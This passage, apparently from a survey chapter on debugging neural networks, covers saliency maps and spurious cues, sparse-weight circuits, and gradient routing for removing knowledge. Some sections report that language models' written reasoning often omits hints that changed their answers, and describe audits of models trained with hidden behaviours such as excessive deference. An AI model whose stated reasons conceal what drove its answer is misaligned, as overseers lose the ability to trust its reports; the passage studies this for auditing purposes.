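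The participants rejected models with the other three defects mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a map. Explanations matter most when a model relies on a false cue, because it can still give right answers. The participants were also least sure about this defect. Most of them noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on predictions in a subject they know less well than dogs.

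### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can add or remove the tag and see whether the model's predictions change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations help an engineer who has no such suspicion. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of pictures in sets of hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. A faulty model moved more than 85% and a normal model fewer than 10%.

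The methods highlighted a visible tag when applied to the faulty models, but often did so for normal models too. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared gradient maps with an ideal map of the tag alone. The similarity was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not. No method reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

The researchers also compared the two models' maps of pictures without the cue, since an unsuspecting engineer might have only such pictures. They conclude that these maps do not reveal a visible cue, but their scores fit that conclusion poorly. In the hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the maps differed. However, an engineer rarely has a normal model for comparison and would have to notice something odd in the faulty model's maps alone.

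The 2022 study included a larger user test with 200 people. Participants in half of the conditions received a warning about possible false cues. The test included SmoothGrad, a gradient method; TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user specifies; and influence functions, which find the training pictures that most affected an answer. The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

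| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which was not low enough to count as a rejection. Participants rejected the model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. This makes sense because TCAV can test for a tag only if someone thinks to check for tags.

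*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a user study in which people learned from examples to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who also saw irrelevant explanation maps predicted the decisions less well than those who saw no maps.

Explanations may fail to reveal defects partly because people overlook the evidence in them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained a second network to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. They used simple drawings of shapes and trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each planted cue, keeping 30 of each for the final test. When the cue was a small square, the second network was right 80% of the time using saliency maps and 89% using influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. With saliency maps, it was right 84% of the time even on pictures from the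 affected class that lacked the square. The explanations therefore contained information that people would probably miss. However, the second network had learned from many models with the same cue, so the experiment does not show that it could detect a new cue.

### Whether maps follow the network or the picture

Some maps highlight a false cue simply because it is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it gave no clue. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned the false cue. Their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when watermarks became equally common on both animals.

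The researchers then measured the importance of the watermarked area relative to the picture as a whole. With all five methods they tested, relative importance was about 2 when a test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of how they had trained the network. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% or 3%.

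This may partly reflect what the networks do. A network may need an input that reveals nothing about the signal by itself. For example, if one input is a signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, the best model subtracts the second from the first. Networks that had never seen watermarks also ranked the animals slightly less well when watermarks appeared, at 87% instead of 90%, so the watermarks affected them. But these maps are nearly useless for determining whether a network has learned a false cue, which is what an engineer needs to know.

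A simpler test had a more encouraging result. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to treat a white square in the corner as the sign of a car. Its accuracy was 98% on pictures with the square and 63% on pictures without it. The brightest point of the gradient map was in that corner for 96% of pictures with the square, and Grad-CAM's was there for all of them. In a network trained without the square, the brightest point was rarely there. The result may differ from that of the watermark test because this cue was much stronger and the test counted only the brightest point instead of averaging over an area. Grad-CAM also pointed to the corner in 92% of pictures that had no square, so an engineer who knew nothing about the cue might well wonder why it highlighted an empty corner.

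Concept-based explanations have problems too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers to rely on a planted shortcut to different degrees. As reliance on the shortcut grew and accuracy on clean pictures fell, the importance that explanations gave to real concepts should also have fallen. For one method, PCBM, it rose on pictures of faces, with a correlation of −0.84 between importance and clean accuracy. On a second dataset the correlation was −0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance.

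### Asking a model for its reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph shows two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. If Haiku made a mistake in such a sum, an engineer who trusted this description would look for a carrying step that does not appear in the graph.

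Researchers often plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, to measure how often a model's stated reasons are right. If removing the hint changes the answer, the hint was a cause. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Other studies reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than ordinary ones, but that their reasoning is also often unfaithful on natural questions with no planted hint.

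The more recent *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes both cases where a hint changed the model's answer and cases where it agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. When asked to explain its answers, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, was right about the hint's role 59% of the time. Training it on explanations of its own behaviour raised this to 68%. Claude Opus 4.8, judging Qwen's answers from the same conversations, was right 64% of the time.

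Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have special access to their own workings. They trained two smaller models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, then trained each to predict the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. An engineer therefore has reason to treat a model's account of itself much like a well-informed observer's guess.

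### Looking inside when the stated reason is missing or false

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, tools that examine its activity might explain its decisions better. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this with 720 versions of a small language model, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. Some versions learned to state their true rule, others gave no reason, and the rest stated a false rule based on entirely different facts. For example, a model might decide by the level of oversight but name the user's authorisation as its reason.

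A stronger language model received ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions. When the stated reasons were true, reading them worked at least as well as using any tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Gradient scores tended to reflect which facts affected the decision, while most other tools mainly reflected which facts were present.

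Results with planted behaviour may depend on how researchers planted it. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. The agent did best with tools that used only the models' outputs, and it uncovered the behaviours much more easily with some training methods than with others. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that how easily tools can identify a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method.

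Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`. Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model stated a wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names were evidently causing it.

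The researchers used many experiments like this to test three tools that read a model's activity, including sparse autoencoders. A strong language model had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the thing the change affected and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. One tool describes activity in plain English, and its descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

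This test is demanding because the predictor could not intervene in the model, and some effects may be impossible to predict without an experiment. It also covers only causes that someone can check by editing a prompt. Even so, it is a better guide to ordinary debugging than tests with planted behaviour, because engineers rarely choose how a fault arises.

### Neuron labels and reported findings

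A label for a neuron is also a post hoc explanation, and it can fit the evidence that suggested it but little else. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this for BERT, a language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in one collection of text often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences in another collection could have a quite different one. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a neuron that responds to something complicated can look simple in any one of them. Testing a label on several kinds of text would help expose such cases.

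Whole studies need checking too. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research and compares the results with the written claims. Of the 30 pieces of work they checked, more than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

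AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and people produced 10, so these are not failure rates for published findings. The standard was also strict, since one failed check in any of three runs counted as a failure. Many of the problems were missing software packages or similar obstacles. Among the human-written projects, one lacked the code for two reported sets of experiments and another included a file that would not open. These two problems are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that a finding was false.

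Some problems in the AI-written work were more serious. One report concluded that its evidence strongly supported a circuit whose performance was −4.2% of the original model's. In another case, a rerun found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66, because the original code had an undisclosed limit and used only the first 20 examples. A human reviewer had missed this. Overall, the agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they had not.

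### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about matters such as prison or medical treatment should be made with models simple enough to understand directly, rather than by relying on post hoc explanations. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) calls this approach model-based interpretability, to distinguish it from post hoc interpretability.

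Rudin's main argument is that an explanation completely faithful to a complex model would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Even when it gives the same answer as the model, it may do so for different reasons. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists approximated its scores with a simpler model that used race, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The journalists' model only imitated the scores, so it could not show which variables COMPAS used.

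Rudin also disputes that simple models must be less accurate. She gives a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. An engineer could debug this list much as they would the sorting program, by finding the rule that applied to a person and checking whether it was reasonable. This evidence is strongest for predictions made from tables of meaningful facts. Nobody has a short list of rules that can recognise photographs or hold a conversation as well as a neural network.

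Where a complex model is the only practical choice, even an imperfect explanation may suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Hu and colleagues similarly treat mechanisms found inside networks as sources of predictions to check by other means. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on a picture of a horse. They found that the watermark was much more common on pictures of horses than on other pictures. Clark and colleagues have since shown that the same kind of map highlights watermarks whether or not a network has learned to use them. The map was therefore poor evidence of a fault, but it still led the researchers to a real one.

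Attempted repairs give this reply some support. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on false cues. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent method finds small changes to pictures that would reverse the network's answer, and uses them to make altered pictures for the training data. Grouping saliency maps to identify which pictures contained the cue was less successful, especially when few pictures lacked it.

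An interpretability tool's hypothesis about a defect is only useful if the engineer would not have thought of it anyway. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had not. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to dismiss the tools, but they are a reason to compare a tool's hypotheses with those that people or language models produce without it.

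The reply also applies better to debugging than to the decisions that concern Rudin. An engineer can test an explanation and discard it if it is wrong, but a defendant given an explanation of a risk score usually can't.

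## Networks trained to have separable parts

For tasks too hard for short lists of rules like Rudin's, some researchers still use a neural network but build or train it so that its parts are easier to name and check.

### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has a connection to every number in the residual stream. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described language models without most of these connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest values in each table of weights to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to serve several unrelated functions.

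The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They used gradient descent to choose which nodes to keep, and froze the others at their average activity. A node can be as small as one neuron or one channel, meaning a single number in the stream or in an attention head. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

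These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits from an ordinary "dense" model with a similar overall loss. In the reverse test, the full model did the task much worse after the researchers removed only the circuit's nodes.

### How one model closes a quotation

In one task, a Python string begins with either `("` or `('`, and the model has to close it with the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

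1. At the token that opens the string, the first MLP layer writes two numbers into the stream. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it shows where a string begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer gives most weight to the token where the first number is positive.
3. The head copies the second number from that token. A positive value makes `")` more likely, and a negative value makes `')` more likely.

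If the model closed a double-quoted string with a single quote, an engineer could check whether the second number was positive at the opening token, and then whether the head had given that token enough weight. Python's rules determine the right value at each step. The researchers still worked out the descriptions after training, but these descriptions are much closer to the specification of `insert` than to a label such as "Bible verses".

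The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an engineer could examine all of them. Most behaviour involves more complicated circuits. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working through each by hand. In the circuit that decides how to close a list, the components have about 1,500 connections.

### Predicting failures from a circuit

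The list circuit is the best example of debugging in these models. The model must end a simple list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, one bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so the threshold separates them. But two brackets in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so a long nested list looks like a simple one. An extra bracket in an earlier comment makes a simple list look nested.

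Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the model. The wrong answers on long lists also occurred in the full, unpruned model and closely followed the falling average. An engineer can therefore tell that the head fails because it divides the number of brackets by the length of the text, when it should only count them. The researchers did not repair this step, so they did not test whether a local repair would leave other behaviour intact.

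### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out training the most capable models this way.

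In a model with a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In his 2025 post announcing the paper, Leo Gao says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

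Sparse models might also help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and that of a small dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same method had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary.

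### Whether pruning finds the circuit the model uses

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. They usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four further results suggest that the circuits do not show how the models work:

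- **A nonsense task.** Drori looked for a circuit that would follow a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head gives most weight to the name when it chooses the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head weights all tokens equally. It still works because the remaining nodes respond strongly only to names.
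- **Changed roles.** One node distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences whose two names differed in gender, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name also worked. Many of the 77 successful runs found only this wrong rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it must have been doing something else.

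The changed roles matter most for debugging. An engineer who checked the node for questions against its description in the full model would wrongly conclude that the node was faulty, because the description was true only of the pruned version.

Drori's method may have caused some of the trouble. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but concedes that using their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. The LayerNorm effect described earlier also lets a few nodes perform the function of many. Preventing this made circuits larger, and it improved behaviour on new sentences in one model but worsened it in another. Drori concludes that the pruning is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

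One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but thought the evidence of changed roles was very clear. Another had seen similar problems with a different method. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove a set whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. This commenter suggested having an opponent choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works for the worst choice.

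Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard of faithfulness, which lets discarded nodes take any value they normally have. Their list circuit has better support than Drori's circuits because it correctly predicted new failures in the full model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed single weights from unpruned models and had a language model describe where in a text each weight mattered. They tested each description by restoring the weight only at the places the description covers, and then only at all other places. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it at the described places undoes 0.008 of this, and restoring it elsewhere undoes 0.002, the description scores 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75.

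In a model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights had short descriptions that reliably passed when tested on new text. In Drori's sparse model, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to describe, though most still have no good short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it should contribute.

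### Sparse or modular weights are not enough

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether removing weights from a trained network has the same benefit. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct clusters, but the circuits for recognising particular classes, which used about 15% of the original network's nodes, became slightly larger. Zhang limited the LayerNorm effect and compared only circuits that matched their own models equally well.

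In the same study, Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, and accuracy fell more for some classes than for others. Restoring the removed weights inside a class's original circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. Zhang could thus use the circuit to locate the repair, but the fault was already known and the original weights were available to put back.

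Other researchers encourage modules during training. Liu and colleagues' Brain-Inspired Modular Training gives each neuron a position and penalises long connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together. According to Seet and colleagues, this makes networks more modular and interpretable with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks. Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to form clusters that interact little. The networks' circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not specialise more in particular tasks.

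### Additive models, trees and localised hardware

For data in tables, engineers can avoid the problem by using models with simpler parts. A generalised additive model computes a separate function of each input and adds the results:

score = constant + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + …

A bank could plot *f*₂ by itself. If the curve rose for debts above a certain amount, a loan officer could say this was wrong, because owing more should not make an applicant more creditworthy. Flattening the curve there would change only the scores of applicants with debts in that range. The repair could still do harm if the rise had been compensating for an error in *f*₁, for instance because people with large debts often have high incomes.

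Such a model cannot represent a rule like "debt matters only when income is low" without an extra term for that pair of inputs. The 84 inputs of the motorway network described earlier would form 3,486 possible pairs, not counting larger combinations. Replacing each curve with a small neural network makes the curves more flexible but does not remove this limit.

A decision tree tests one input at a time, so an engineer can follow the path that led to a wrong answer. Single trees often generalise poorly, so practitioners usually combine many. In gradient boosting, each new tree learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so its output makes little sense alone. Seet and colleagues note that combined trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data but not on images or text.

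Seet and colleagues draw a lesson for hardware from these models. Graphics chips exchange huge amounts of data quickly, which favours networks where everything connects to everything. If communication were slow and limited, designers would have to use more localised models, in which each part does more work by itself. Seet and colleagues suggest that such models would be easier to interpret, but they argue by analogy and report no experiments.

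Localisation may not be enough to make a network interpretable, since the human brain is localised and still very hard to interpret. Seet and colleagues attribute this to the complicated functions that biological neurons compute. But their proposal also makes each part more complex, so it would help only if designers could restrict the parts to functions that people understand. One of their more promising options, molecules that compute by changing shape, is not yet practical to make.

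### Training chosen knowledge into chosen weights

None of these methods lets an engineer decide in advance what a particular neuron in a language model is for. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which examples can change which weights. In its simplest form, the training rule becomes

new weight = old weight − (step size × mask × gradient),

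where the mask is 1 if the current example may change that weight and 0 if it may not.

In the first experiment, a network was trained to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with half of the numbers assigned to the digits 0 to 4 and the other half to 5 to 9. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same blur for every picture of a 0 to 4.

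Researchers assigned the word "California" to the first number in the residual stream of a language model with 303 million weights. The stream's individual numbers normally have no particular meaning, but adding to this one made the model write about California. Related words that had not been assigned, such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", also became associated with it. The researchers call this absorption, and it is useful when nobody can label every relevant example.

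The method can remove dangerous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Biology articles could change only those parts, which were switched off for articles clearly about something else. Setting the reserved parts to zero after training removed much of the model's knowledge of biology. Relearning it took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model. The model also learned general knowledge 6% more slowly.

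Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer:

layer output = core(*h*) + sum of (switch × module(*h*)).

Each switch is 1 or 0. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module, but updates the core only some of the time. During general training, a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

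With the virology module off, the model should do about as well on virology as one that never read virology papers, and it should not get worse at other subjects. Roland and colleagues found that their models closely matched this standard at every size. The separation also held when only half the training data had labels. A model with a module switched off was then as good at that subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Leaving the labelled papers out of training instead gave a figure of 85%, because the model learned from the unlabelled ones.

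These modules have intended functions, so an engineer can detect one kind of fault by turning a module off. If the model can still answer virology questions with the virology module off, the knowledge has leaked into the core. But if the model gives a wrong answer about a virus, the fault is harder to locate, because the core was also active and there is no specification of what the module should have added to the stream. As with a "machine learning constituent" in aviation, the requirement applies to the module as a whole.

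The experiments also concern knowledge, not conduct such as honesty. Cloud and colleagues came closest to testing conduct when they trained a network to move to two kinds of square in a toy game. They trained each habit into its own module and could remove one by switching off its module. Roland and colleagues do not know whether their modules would stay separate when developers later train a model to follow instructions.

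Separable parts are harder to find in a network that was not trained to have them. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports an attempt to break the weights of a model with 67 million parameters into components and delete 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged the model's handling of related facts or general text. Searches for different facts sometimes led to the same component.

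### The four conditions, route by route

The smallest parts with checkable roles come from small models or simple data, while the billion-weight models have separate parts only for broad subjects.

| Route | Stated function | Part can be checked alone | Failure traced to the part | Repair leaves the rest intact | Where shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Worked out after training | Partly, in a few circuits | Yes, for closing lists | Not tested | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
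| Penalty on long connections | None assigned | Perhaps, if modules are distinct | Not shown | Not shown | Small tasks |
| Additive models and single trees | Yes, where people know how an input should matter | Yes | Yes | Often | Data in tables |
| Localised hardware | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No experiments |
| Knowledge trained into chosen modules | Yes, for a whole subject | Only by switching it on or off | For leaks, but not for wrong answers | Yes, when removing a subject | Up to 5 billion weights |
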